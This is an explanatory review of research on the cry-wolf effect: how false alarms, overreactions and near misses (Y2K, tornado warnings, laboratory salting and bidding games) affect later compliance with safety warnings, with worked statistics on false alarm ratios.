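# False alarms and later complacency: whether overreaction weakens compliance with safety measures

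## What counts as a false alarm and why it might weaken later caution

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. Forecasters, doctors, engineers and governments all raise false alarms, and many people who run warning systems worry that each one weakens the next warning. The cry-wolf effect, named after the fable of the boy who cried wolf, is a fall in protective action caused by earlier false alarms. Protective action means following the instructions in a warning, such as taking shelter, getting vaccinated or checking a computer's result. People are complacent when they take less care than the present danger warrants.

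The idea that false alarms weaken later caution is intuitive, and officials act on it. As Hurricane Sandy approached the northeastern United States in October 2012, a resident in its path told a reporter they feared people would tune out after so many earlier storms had come to nothing. The National Weather Service's own warning urged anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, uses the episode to explain why agencies are right to be wary. But the episode doesn't show that people actually stopped listening, and research on the question is divided. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that much of the research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes reported no cry-wolf effect, while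 several recent analyses of tornado warnings did report one.

### The four outcomes of a warning

A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by the event. A warning followed by the event is a hit, an event without a warning is a miss, and no warning and no event is a correct silence. The US National Weather Service applies this scheme strictly to tornadoes. It counts a warning as a false alarm unless a tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force. The warning is still a false alarm if a tornado touches down just outside the area or just after the warning expires.

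The false alarm ratio is the share of all warnings issued that turn out to be false alarms:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of uneventful occasions on which someone issued a warning: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences). Even meteorologists mix them up. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), in which researchers corrected the same mistake in their own earlier article, counted 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007. Ten of them used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

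The two numbers can be wildly different when the event is rare. Suppose a dangerous storm hits a town on 1 day in 100, and the town has a good detector, which gives warning of 90% of the storms and wrongly sounds on only 5% of the quiet days. Over 10,000 days the tally looks like this:

| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 9,405 correct silences | 9,415 |
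| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false alarm rate is 5%, which sounds excellent. The false alarm ratio is 495 ÷ 585, or about 85%. Nothing is wrong with the detector. There are simply 99 quiet days for every stormy one, so a small error on the quiet days swamps a large success on the stormy ones. In general, if the event has probability *p*, the detector catches a share *h* of events and wrongly sounds on a share *f* of quiet occasions, then

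false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*]

If the same detector is used where storms come on 1 day in 5, the false alarm ratio drops to 18%. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that the forecasters are careless or too quick to warn.

A high false alarm ratio also doesn't prove that the warning is useless. In the example, a warning raises the chance of a storm from 1% to about 15%, and silence lowers it to about 0.1%. The town could set the detector to a stricter threshold, so that it sounded on 1% of quiet days and caught 60% of storms. The false alarm ratio would fall to 62%, but the misses would rise from 10 to 40. If a miss does enough harm, the stricter threshold is worse. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, accepts that forecasters may deliberately over-forecast a rare event such as fog at an airport. US tornado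 forecasters face a similar tradeoff, and roughly three in four of their warnings were false alarms in the years before Trainor and colleagues wrote.

### False alarms, overreactions and averted dangers

Not everyone defines a false alarm as forecasters do. Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people in US counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked them what a false alarm is. About 41% described something close to the official meaning, a reasonable warning of something that did not happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of these spoke of being lied to. Nearly 9% could not say. Respondents who thought of false alarms as unjustified also tended to think that their area had more of them, though the correlation was weak (about 0.15).

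That 35% are confusing whether the event happened with whether the response was reasonable. An overreaction is a set of protective measures more burdensome than the danger justified, judged on what people knew at the time. The response to a false alarm can be reasonable. If a mayor evacuates a valley because a dam has a 15% chance of failing, and the dam holds, the alarm was false but the decision may still have been right. People can also overreact to an accurate warning. Suppose a forecast says the river will flood only the lowest street, the mayor empties the whole city for a week, and the river floods as predicted. The warning was correct, but the measures were excessive. People who lost a week's wages may well take the next order less seriously, even though the flood gave them no reason to distrust the forecast.

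A danger that fails to appear because people acted on the warning is harder to classify. Nothing happens whether a danger was averted or never existed, so a successful precaution can make a real danger look imaginary. That effect is called the "prevention paradox" here, though epidemiologists also use the phrase for the fact that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low risk.

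The Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is the standard example, though people still argue about it. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program that read "00" might treat it as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates and sorting orders wrong. During the 1990s officials and newspapers warned of power cuts, grounded aircraft and lost bank records. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. On 1 January 2000 some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed people twice, and a US spy satellite system worked badly for a time, but very little else went wrong.

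Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the danger was real and that the repairs removed it. His best evidence comes from tests made before 2000. In 1997 Chrysler turned the clocks of an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system shut down and would let nobody in or out. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those had faults. That is only about three controllers, but Kraft had to stop a production line if it could not trust the controller that ran it. Thomas is not a neutral party, since he had led the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte, but that does not change the result of the Chrysler test.

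Quiggin (2004), an economist who had called the scare overblown in print before 2000, reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Y2K scare*. He argues that most of the money was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for faults and fixed them as they came. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small firms everywhere left their systems alone. If repairs had prevented a disaster, the places without repairs should have had one, but they didn't. Little had gone wrong during 1999 either, although the consultancy Gartner's estimate was that about 35% of all failures should already have occurred by then.

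In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that the calm abroad surprised it. It suggested that countries that were behind had made quick repairs in the last two months by drawing on other countries' experience, that multinational companies had fixed their local systems, and that extra staff and manual back-ups had caught faults early. It also noted that nobody had much reason to report faults, and that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of those countries. Quiggin reasonably answers part of this by arguing that if latecomers could borrow the fixes so cheaply, other countries would have done well to copy the latecomers.

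The comparison with unprepared countries is the strongest evidence on either side. It weighs heavily against the idea that spending $100 billion saved America from collapse, though it does not show that the critical repairs were pointless. Much of this judgement also relies on hindsight. In late 1998 and early 1999 the projected failure rate for embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices) was 2–3%, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 brought the prediction down to 0.001%. The committee defends the spending as prudent given the earlier figure, even if it looks absurd given the later one. Quiggin replies that the evidence of early 1999 was already enough to justify a cheaper strategy. He adds that managers had every incentive to overspend, because they risked blame for a failure if they spent too little and could credit the spending if nothing went wrong.

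How cautious people are later depends more on what they believed about a danger than on who was right about it. Quiggin cites a 2000 survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers, in which 63% thought Y2K was mostly hype. Writing twenty-five years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin says that for most people it was "another panic and false alarm". So a danger can come to be seen as a false alarm whether or not it was one. Neither Quiggin nor the committee measured whether that reputation made anyone careless. The committee claimed that executives now took threats to computer systems more seriously, but it was writing two months after 1 January 2000 and had spent two years urging people to prepare.

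### Four ways a false alarm could weaken caution

Suppose the storm siren in the example town has sounded a dozen times in a few years without a storm, and fewer people now go to the cellar. This decline could have at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

The residents may have stopped believing the weather office. Each siren without a storm is evidence about how good the office is, and a sensible listener should use it. Imagine a newcomer who thinks the siren is equally likely to be the good detector described above, whose warnings come true 15% of the time, or a useless one that sounds at random, whose warnings come true 1% of the time. One false alarm lowers the newcomer's confidence that the detector is good from 50% to 46%, because even a good detector's warnings are usually wrong. Five in a row lower it to 31%, and a single hit after those five raises it to 88%. So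 one false alarm should hardly matter, a long run should matter somewhat, and a success should restore most of the lost confidence. A resident who already knows the detector's record should learn almost nothing from another false alarm.

Discounting of this kind can be rational. If a siren sounds at random, people who ignore it lose nothing, and they are not complacent, because they are taking as much care as the danger warrants. Discounting is harmful when a resident takes five false alarms as proof that a siren is useless, since a good siren would produce such a run about 43% of the time. Explaining false alarms should help. Mackie reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, and she recommends that agencies state the uncertainty in every warning. She also compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which nobody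 regrets buying just because the house did not burn. The comparison is fair for one warning but less so for a hundred, because a household can reasonably ask whether it is giving up too much for the protection.

Lost credibility should affect a source's other warnings, but not warnings from other sources. Residents who distrust the weather office would also doubt its heatwave warnings but still respond to the fire brigade. Their doubt about heatwave warnings would be a spillover, an effect on behaviour that the original measure did not cover.

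Habituation is the gradual weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequences. It occurs in people and animals, and it requires no judgement about accuracy. If habituation is why people ignore a siren, the weaker response should be specific to that signal. A new tone should send people back to shelter even if the same office sounds it with the same record, and a telephone warning from that office should work as well as ever. The effect should also depend heavily on the number of soundings, so habituation cannot explain much after one dramatic false alarm. Frequent alarms can weaken the response even when each is technically correct, if none of them calls for action. This is central to alarm fatigue, the slower or rarer response to alarms that come too often and require no action.

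Residents can also trust the office and hear the siren but decide, after sitting through twelve warnings without damage, that storms are not much of a threat to them. Because they now rate the danger lower, they should respond less to a storm warning from anybody and take fewer precautions that don't depend on a warning, such as buying insurance or clearing gutters. Their response to a fire alarm should not change. The prevention paradox strengthens this belief about storms, because people who see an averted danger as imaginary will rate the next danger of that kind lower. Near misses can strengthen it too. Mackie uses the term for an event without a warning that could have done harm but did not, and notes that the public has trouble telling these from false alarms.

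Reactance is the urge to resist a demand because it restricts one's freedom, whatever one thinks of the danger. If the mayor had sent police to march people into their cellars, some would resist next time even if the storm had come and the cellar had saved them. Advice to shelter should provoke little reactance and an order a lot, and the reactance may spread to other orders from the same mayor. Because reactance can occur without a false alarm, lower compliance after a mandate does not by itself show that people have stopped believing in the danger.

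Real cases will mix these. Mackie also takes a social explanation from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. People who responded to a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it, and embarrassment makes them more reluctant to act next time without changing what they believe about storms.

### What would show a cry-wolf effect

Good evidence for a cry-wolf effect has to show what people did. Asking them what they would do in a future storm is easy, but it mostly measures attitudes. Trainor and colleagues did better by telephoning people within about a month of a real tornado or warning and asking whether they had sheltered, looked for more information, protected their property or done nothing. The answers were still self-reported, though, and came from the roughly 11% of people who could be reached by landline and agreed to talk. Women, white people and over-65s were overrepresented.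 Records that do not depend on memory, such as vaccination registers or computer logs of who answered an alarm, are better evidence. Deaths and injuries matter most, but they only indirectly measure whether people heeded a warning.

Testing whether false alarms weaken later caution requires a comparison group. Fewer people may go to the cellar this year because the storms are weaker, because the siren is broken on the north side or because younger people have moved in. The test should therefore check whether caution fell further among people who had lived through more false alarms than among otherwise similar people who had lived through fewer. Similar people are hard to find because places with many false alarms differ from places with few in their weather, housing and forecasters. An experiment that assigns false alarms at random avoids this problem, which makes it very useful even if the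 danger in it is artificial.

The requirement that studies most easily miss is to measure compliance after people learn that the alarm was false. A false alarm can't teach them anything before then, so a decline that began earlier must have another cause. That moment was unmistakable for Y2K but is unclear for tornadoes, because the weather service has no system for telling the public that a warning proved false, and residents have to work it out from what they saw and heard. An overreaction may not come to light for years, if ever, and a fall in compliance in the meantime may reflect the burden of the measures or resentment at being forced to follow them.

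## Laboratory experiments with repeated false alarms

In some of the earliest experiments on false alarms, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks, cancelled the shocks, and studied how they responded to the next threat. He chose an intense threat because he thought personality matters less when a situation is overwhelming. The first experiments involved only a threat and people's fear of it. Later ones added factors such as the spacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat, a way for people to protect themselves, and time pressure.

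The science magazine Nautilus sums up his finding as a loss of credibility with every false alarm. As a threat became less credible, it also frightened people somewhat less. But someone who is calmer the second time may still take cover, and the weaker fear reaction could also be habituation.

### Sixty nights of road salting

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured decisions instead of fear. Psychology students managed a company that salted a town's roads. On each of 60 simulated nights, the student saw a forecast of the overnight low and either paid $1,000 to salt or risked a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The money was virtual, but a good final balance earned a few real dollars. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

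Most of the students also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold that differed between groups. Some students in each group also saw the chance of frost itself. LeClerc's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, on which the article is based, reports the results in detail. The last two columns below give a score for how closely students followed the advice. A score of 1.00 means their decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who never saw it, and 1.10 means they matched it 10% more often.

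| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Frosts without advice to salt | Score, advice only | Score, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The best advice in the table, at the 20% threshold, was wrong nearly two times in three. Students at the 10% threshold got nine more false alarms and followed the advice less. With the two forecast formats pooled, the score was 1.05 at the 10% threshold and 1.16 at the 20% threshold, a statistically significant difference. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore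 warnings, which seems about right.

Modest cuts in false alarms didn't improve compliance. When the threshold rose from 20% to 30%, the false alarm ratio fell from 64% to 60%, and the score for students with advice alone went from 1.11 to 1.10. At the 40% threshold the advice had no influence, probably because 11 of the 18 frosts came without a warning, which gave students good reason not to rely on silence. The score covers both kinds of advice, so it mixes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) with reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent).

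Students at the 40% threshold still gave the forecasts the highest average trust rating of any group, 2.76 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.33 at the 10% threshold. Based on trust ratings alone, the 40% threshold would have appeared to work best.

Some of the drop at the 10% threshold may reflect good sense rather than a cry-wolf effect. Lowering the threshold added bad advice as well as false alarms, because the 11 extra recommendations were for nights with a 10–20% chance of frost, when salting wasn't worth the money. All the students could see the temperature forecast, so a mild forecast gave them a good reason to ignore advice to salt, whatever had happened on earlier nights. The scores fit this explanation, since showing the probability raised them clearly at the 20% and 30% thresholds but hardly at all at 10%.

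People can also give up on a system long before they have enough evidence to judge it. In an earlier version of the task, about 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and the students followed the advice for only three nights on average. LeClerc also told students how the program arrived at its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run, but this made no difference.

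### The same warning after different histories

A cleaner test would give everyone the same kind of warning and vary only their earlier experience. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran such a test online with 2,000 residents of the United Kingdom. Participants played ten "seasons". In each one they had 500 points, worth £5, which they would lose in an extreme season unless they had protection. They saw a forecast, such as a 70% chance of an extreme season, with a warning if the chance was 60% or more. Then they stated the most they would pay for protection.

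The price was a random number between 0 and 500. Someone who bid 300 and faced a price of 200 paid the 200 and kept 300 points whatever the weather. If the price was 400, the same person went unprotected and ended up with either 500 points or nothing. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what protection is worth to them. Participants learned after each season whether it had been extreme, but the computer picked only one season at the end to count for money.

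One group got accurate forecasts, and about 25% of its warnings were false alarms. Another group got forecasts that often presented a low risk as a high one, and about 58% of its warnings were false alarms. A third group got forecasts that missed many extreme seasons. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, so any difference in bids after a warning had to come from the previous nine seasons.

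After a warning in that last season, the accurate group bid 330 points on average and the false-alarm group bid 305. The gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Every price was equally likely, so these bids would buy protection 66% and 61% of the time, respectively. Without a warning, both groups bid 170, which would buy it 34% of the time. A warning therefore still raised bids by 135 points among people who had experienced many false alarms, compared with 160 points among those who had not.

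This is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect exists, because the participants had money at stake and did not choose their group. But they discounted the warnings far less than the record justified. Only 42% of warnings came true in the false-alarm group, so a risk-neutral participant who relied only on this record would have bid about 211 points. The same calculation gives about 373 points for the accurate group. The expected gap between the groups was therefore about 160 points, but the actual gap was 25. Nine seasons are too few to learn a record exactly, but the shortfall is still striking.

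The false-alarm group also apparently didn't notice how bad its forecasts were. Extreme seasons followed about 82% of the forecasts without a warning, so they were more likely after no warning than after a warning. But each participant saw only one or two seasons without a warning, and in those seasons the group bid no more than the group with accurate forecasts.

Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found a similar insensitivity when they tested what people would pay for a warning system. When the danger was unlikely, people did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of false alarms. Ugarov et al. think this is most likely because people fail to work out how the frequency of errors affects the system's cost to them.

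Hembach-Stunden and colleagues reported two other results that matter for setting a warning threshold. Participants who had experienced many missed events bid more afterwards, both with a warning (349 points) and without one (202). False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final bid about as much as those in the last three, while the effect of early misses faded. This suggests trust in warnings is hard to regain, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and the whole game took about ten minutes.

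### Stating the probability

Adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance more than any cut in false alarms that LeClerc and Joslyn tried. At the 20% threshold, the probability raised the score for following advice from 1.11 to 1.20. The expected cost of a student's decisions fell from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with $920 for someone who always followed the advice. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, so students who got advice without a probability did worse than if they had ignored the forecast and always salted.

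This is probably because a mild night doesn't discredit a forecast of a 25% chance of frost, but it makes a flat instruction to salt look like a mistake. A probability also lets people who worry more, or have more to lose, act on a lower risk than their neighbours would. In the bidding experiment, people who had received false alarms raised their bids in response to higher stated probabilities as much as people who had received accurate forecasts. But that experiment can't show that stating a probability helps, because every participant saw one.

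Stating the probability can also reduce precautions. In an earlier road-salting experiment, LeClerc found that when the chance of frost was roughly 17–23%, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Salting was the better choice on those nights, but a one-in-five chance apparently seemed low to the students. Giving an accurate probability may therefore weaken protective action when a danger is unlikely but severe enough to justify precautions, as is the case with many of the most important alarms.

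### When luck prevents the disaster

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. This is broader than Mackie's use of the term for an event without a warning. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and clearly better than the one who failed, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

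In another of their experiments, students ran the daily operations of a wheeled vehicle and earned money according to their results. Dillon and Tinsley gave only some of them a paragraph about earlier near misses, and those students chose riskier options than the others. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss lowers the risk people feel without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure.

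In both false alarms and near misses, people expect harm that does not occur. A false alarm is some evidence that the warning system is unreliable, but a near miss is evidence that the danger is real, so people who relax after a near miss are drawing the wrong conclusion. An event can be both, as when a hurricane turns away from a town in the final hours and the forecaster's false alarm is also a near miss for the residents.

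Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Those who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks the next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred take more care. An agency may therefore do more good by explaining how close a hurricane came than by apologising for the warning.

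### From a ten-minute game to a pandemic

The participants in these experiments faced many warnings in one sitting, learned quickly whether each had come true, and risked very little. Pandemic alarms come years apart, their outcomes can stay in dispute for years afterward, and the stakes are enormous. It is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate the cry-wolf effect for pandemic alarms.

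The number of false alarms in the bidding experiment suggests that its result overstates the effect of a single unnecessary pandemic alarm. The false-alarm group had about four false alarms in nine seasons, and the accurate group had about one. Those three extra false alarms lowered bids by 8%. Someone who has lived through only one unnecessary pandemic alarm has much less experience to judge by, and has years to forget it.

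However, false alarms may weaken trust more for pandemics than they did in the experiment, because pandemics are rare. The road froze on 18 of the 60 nights, and half of the seasons were extreme, so participants regularly saw warnings come true, which should restore trust. People who hear a pandemic warning once a decade may never see one come true. LeClerc also reviews research in which people who learned the odds from experience, rather than from a description, tended to underrate unlikely events. He suspects that repeated false alarms make this worse.

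Higher stakes outside the laboratory could make people more or less tolerant of false alarms. People who would gamble a few points may be unwilling to gamble their lives, which should make them more tolerant. But salting a virtual road costs no real money, while closing a business for two months can ruin its owner, who has much more reason to resent a false alarm.

People may learn less than one would expect even from immediate feedback. In *Evidence for Overthinking and Poor Decision Making after Mistakes*, Merrill, Koliba and colleagues (2025) had 746 people play 24 rounds of a flood game. In each round, players chose to evacuate or stay at home, then learned the right answer. Among the 614 who lost money in at least one round, 76% of decisions were right before the first loss and 69% were right afterwards. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because the rounds before a first loss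 cannot include a mistake that lost money. Still, it gives no sign that players reliably improved with practice.

A bigger difference is that participants in these games always learn whether the danger was real, even when they take precautions. Salting a road doesn't change the temperature, so the student still finds out whether the frost came. The games therefore can't measure how much the prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the warning look like a false alarm, reduces later caution.

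The participants also decided alone, whereas people who hear a real alarm tend to check with each other before acting. In January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and it took 38 minutes for a correction to go out. People conferred with neighbours in their driveways, searched online, and wondered why they couldn't hear any sirens. Nautilus reports that in a later survey at least one respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, but others said they would be readier to take precautions next time. These are only predictions, but they suggest that people can react to the same frightening false alarm in opposite ways.

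## Tornado, flood and hurricane warnings

American tornado warnings are probably the best natural test of the cry-wolf effect. They are frequent, about three in four are false alarms, and the National Weather Service records every warning and whether a tornado followed. The false alarm ratio also varies by county, so researchers can compare people exposed to many false alarms with people exposed to few. The stakes are also higher than for students salting a virtual road, because people who ignore a tornado warning can die.

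Four notable studies disagree, and none of them assigned false alarms at random. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people how accurate they thought warnings were, how much they trusted the weather service and how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done in a recent storm. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked a much larger sample about past warnings and found no effect from the county's false-alarm ratio.

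The table gives some results as odds, meaning the chance that someone acts divided by the chance that they don't. Multiplying the odds by 0.82 turns a 50% chance of acting into 45%.

| Study | Data | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Deaths and injuries | One standard deviation more false alarms: 12–29% more deaths, 14–32% more injuries |
| Ripberger and colleagues | A large regional survey | Trust and intended response | People who thought warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to act |
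| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people after 17 storms, 2008–2010 | Reported action | Ten more percentage points of false alarms: odds of any action × 0.82 |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys of 4,162 people, 2016 | Reported action | Ten more percentage points: odds × 1.06 and × 1.03, neither statistically significant |

### Deaths and trust

Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false alarm ratio was higher, in a regression that controlled for how strong each tornado was, how often the area had tornadoes and how much notice people got. The result held for ratios calculated over different areas and periods. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the study period had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

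If they are right, false alarms cause deaths. But casualty records don't show what the victims did, so they can't distinguish people who dismissed the warning from people who believed it but had nowhere to go.

For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia in January 2017. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks that had no storm shelters. All but one of the survivors had followed the threat and responded to it in some way, for example by checking the radar on a phone or waking relatives, even though the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, which could have encouraged complacency. Many had no safe place to shelter.

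The exception was a man who had received many warnings and had seen every tornado go around him. He stayed in his recliner while his wife took cover in the hallway. The tornado killed their next-door neighbour, and he told the interviewers that he would listen next time. His story is a clear example of the cry-wolf effect, but it is only one of 23, and the interviews could not include people who died because they ignored the warning.

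Housing could also produce part of the link between false alarms and deaths. The southeastern United States has many mobile homes and most of the country's tornado deaths. It also seems to have more false alarms than average, since Lim and colleagues found a mean false alarm ratio of about 87% in their respondents' counties. A regression can adjust for housing only as well as the available statistics describe it, so some of housing's effect may be attributed to the false alarm ratio.

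Ripberger and colleagues matched their survey to the weather service's archives and found that people's views of the service's accuracy depended partly on its actual record in their area. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the service less, as in the fable, and people with less trust were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, but missed events in the bidding experiment made people buy more protection, so people can evidently trust a forecaster less and still become more careful.

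A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people's trust in forecasters or their belief that warnings are accurate came first. Someone who likes the local forecaster may forgive or forget the false alarms and then report that the warnings are accurate. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data, where people with more trust in local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. It is also easier to say one would shelter from a hypothetical tornado than to shelter from a real one.

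### What people did in 17 storms

Trainor and colleagues analysed their interviews with logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that someone took protective action. The coefficient on the county's false alarm ratio was −0.020. They entered the ratio as a percentage, so −0.020 is the change for one percentage point, and ten more points multiply the odds by

*e*^(−0.020 × 10) = *e*^(−0.20) ≈ 0.82

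The size of the effect depends heavily on the ratio's units. If the ratio had run from 0 to 1, the same coefficient would mean that going from no false alarms to all false alarms reduced the odds by only 2%. The standard error of 0.007 gives the 0.82 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.94.

A second regression separated sheltering from milder responses. The effect was larger for sheltering:

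| Response, compared with doing nothing | Coefficient per point | Odds multiplied by, for ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for information or protecting property | −0.027 | 0.76 |
| Sheltering | −0.049 | 0.61 |

The correlations between the three responses imply that about 37% of people sheltered, 47% looked for information or protected property, and 16% did nothing. If the false alarm rate were ten points higher, the coefficients imply that about 31% would shelter and 21% would do nothing. The middle group would be about 48%, nearly unchanged, because it would lose some people to inaction and gain others who would have sheltered. So if false alarms caused the difference, people who responded less typically moved to the next weaker response rather than from sheltering to doing nothing.

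Other factors mattered at least as much. Having no family emergency plan reduced the odds of taking any action by about as much as a 38-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate.

Trainor and colleagues call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and protective behaviour, but they urge significant caution. There is good reason to be even more cautious than the confidence interval suggests. Judging by the fit statistics, the two regressions used only about 370 and 320 of the 804 respondents, presumably because the others had not answered every question.

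A more serious problem is that everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so 17 storms provide at most 17 different ratios. If forty neighbours all sheltered because the sky turned black, their responses are not forty independent pieces of evidence about false alarms. The interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if each response were independent.

The storms also differed greatly. Tulsa and Denver each had a warning but no tornado, while Riley County, Kansas, had an EF4 tornado, the second-highest rating on the US damage scale. The regressions controlled for the average number of tornadoes in each county, but not for the strength of the storm, the time of day or the length of notice. People are more likely to shelter when they can see and hear a violent storm coming, whatever their history of false alarms.

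The storm may even have affected the ratio directly, because Trainor and colleagues averaged each county's ratio over three years, including the year of the storm. For example, a county might have had four warnings in that time, the first three of them false. If a tornado followed the fourth, the ratio would be 75%, and many people would shelter because the danger was obvious. Without a tornado, the ratio would be 100%, and fewer people would shelter because they would see only rain. Across many such counties, high ratios would go with less sheltering even if nobody had learned from the earlier false alarms.

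### Four surveys that found no effect

Lim and colleagues surveyed adults in 12 southeastern states online in the summer of 2016, deliberately including about a thousand mobile home residents. They matched each person to the county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years. Their coefficients on the ratio were 0.566 in one pair of surveys and 0.291 in the other. These look much larger than −0.020 because Lim and colleagues entered the ratio as a number from 0 to 1, so each coefficient covers the full range from no false alarms to only false alarms. An increase of ten percentage points in the ratio corresponds to multiplying the odds of action by 1.06 and 1.03.

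Small samples are a poor explanation for the lack of statistical significance here, because the 95% intervals run from about 0.97 to 1.15 and from 0.94 to 1.13, and neither includes the 0.82 that Trainor and colleagues found. Either false alarms affect people differently in different places and years, or at least one of the estimates is inaccurate. The estimate from 17 storms is less reliable, and with a more realistic interval it might not conflict with the larger surveys.

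The larger surveys also have limitations. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties with a false-alarm ratio of 100%, and hardly any lived in counties with a low one. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many warnings a county received. It is 100% whether a county had one warning or thirty, as long as no tornado followed, although residents who received one warning have had far less reason to stop listening. Lim and colleagues tested the number of warnings separately, and it had no significant effect either.

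Part of the five-year record could also have come after the decision it was supposed to explain, because respondents described what they did in a past tornado, which for some may have been years earlier. They may have misremembered what they did, too.

Lim and colleagues asked people who had not acted to choose their reasons from a list. The most common reason, chosen by 1,341 people, was that they did not believe the storm was a threat. A previous experience had led 868 to think they were not in danger, and only 459 did not believe the alert was accurate.

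The surveys also offer little evidence that false alarms make people too embarrassed to act again. On a five-point scale, embarrassment was only 0.12 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, anger did not change significantly, and relief rose by 1.63 points. About 58% of respondents agreed that after a false alarm they were more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they were more likely to second-guess them. These answers don't suggest much resentment, but they are weak evidence about behaviour because people like to describe themselves as sensible.

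### Why the actual ratio might matter when the perceived one doesn't

People have little idea how often tornado warnings are false. About 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. Respondents to the southeastern surveys guessed 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their guesses did not correlate with their county's actual false alarm rate.

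In the 17 storms, the county's actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people acted, but their own view of how common false alarms were did not. This is hard to explain if false alarms work by making people distrust warnings, because people should first have to notice them.

False alarms may affect people who don't keep count of them. Through habituation, someone may get out of bed more slowly for the tenth siren without being able to say how many of the previous nine were false. Custom could have the same effect, since a newcomer to a town where nobody goes to the cellar will probably stay upstairs too, even without having heard a false alarm.

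The question about perceived false alarms may also be a poor measure. Trainor and colleagues called soon after major storms, and people who have just been through a destructive tornado are unlikely to complain about false alarms. Respondents also defined "false alarm" differently. Besides the two common definitions, about 7% thought it meant a malfunction or a siren test, and about 2% said there was no such thing. A regression tends to understate how much an opinion matters when the opinion is measured badly.

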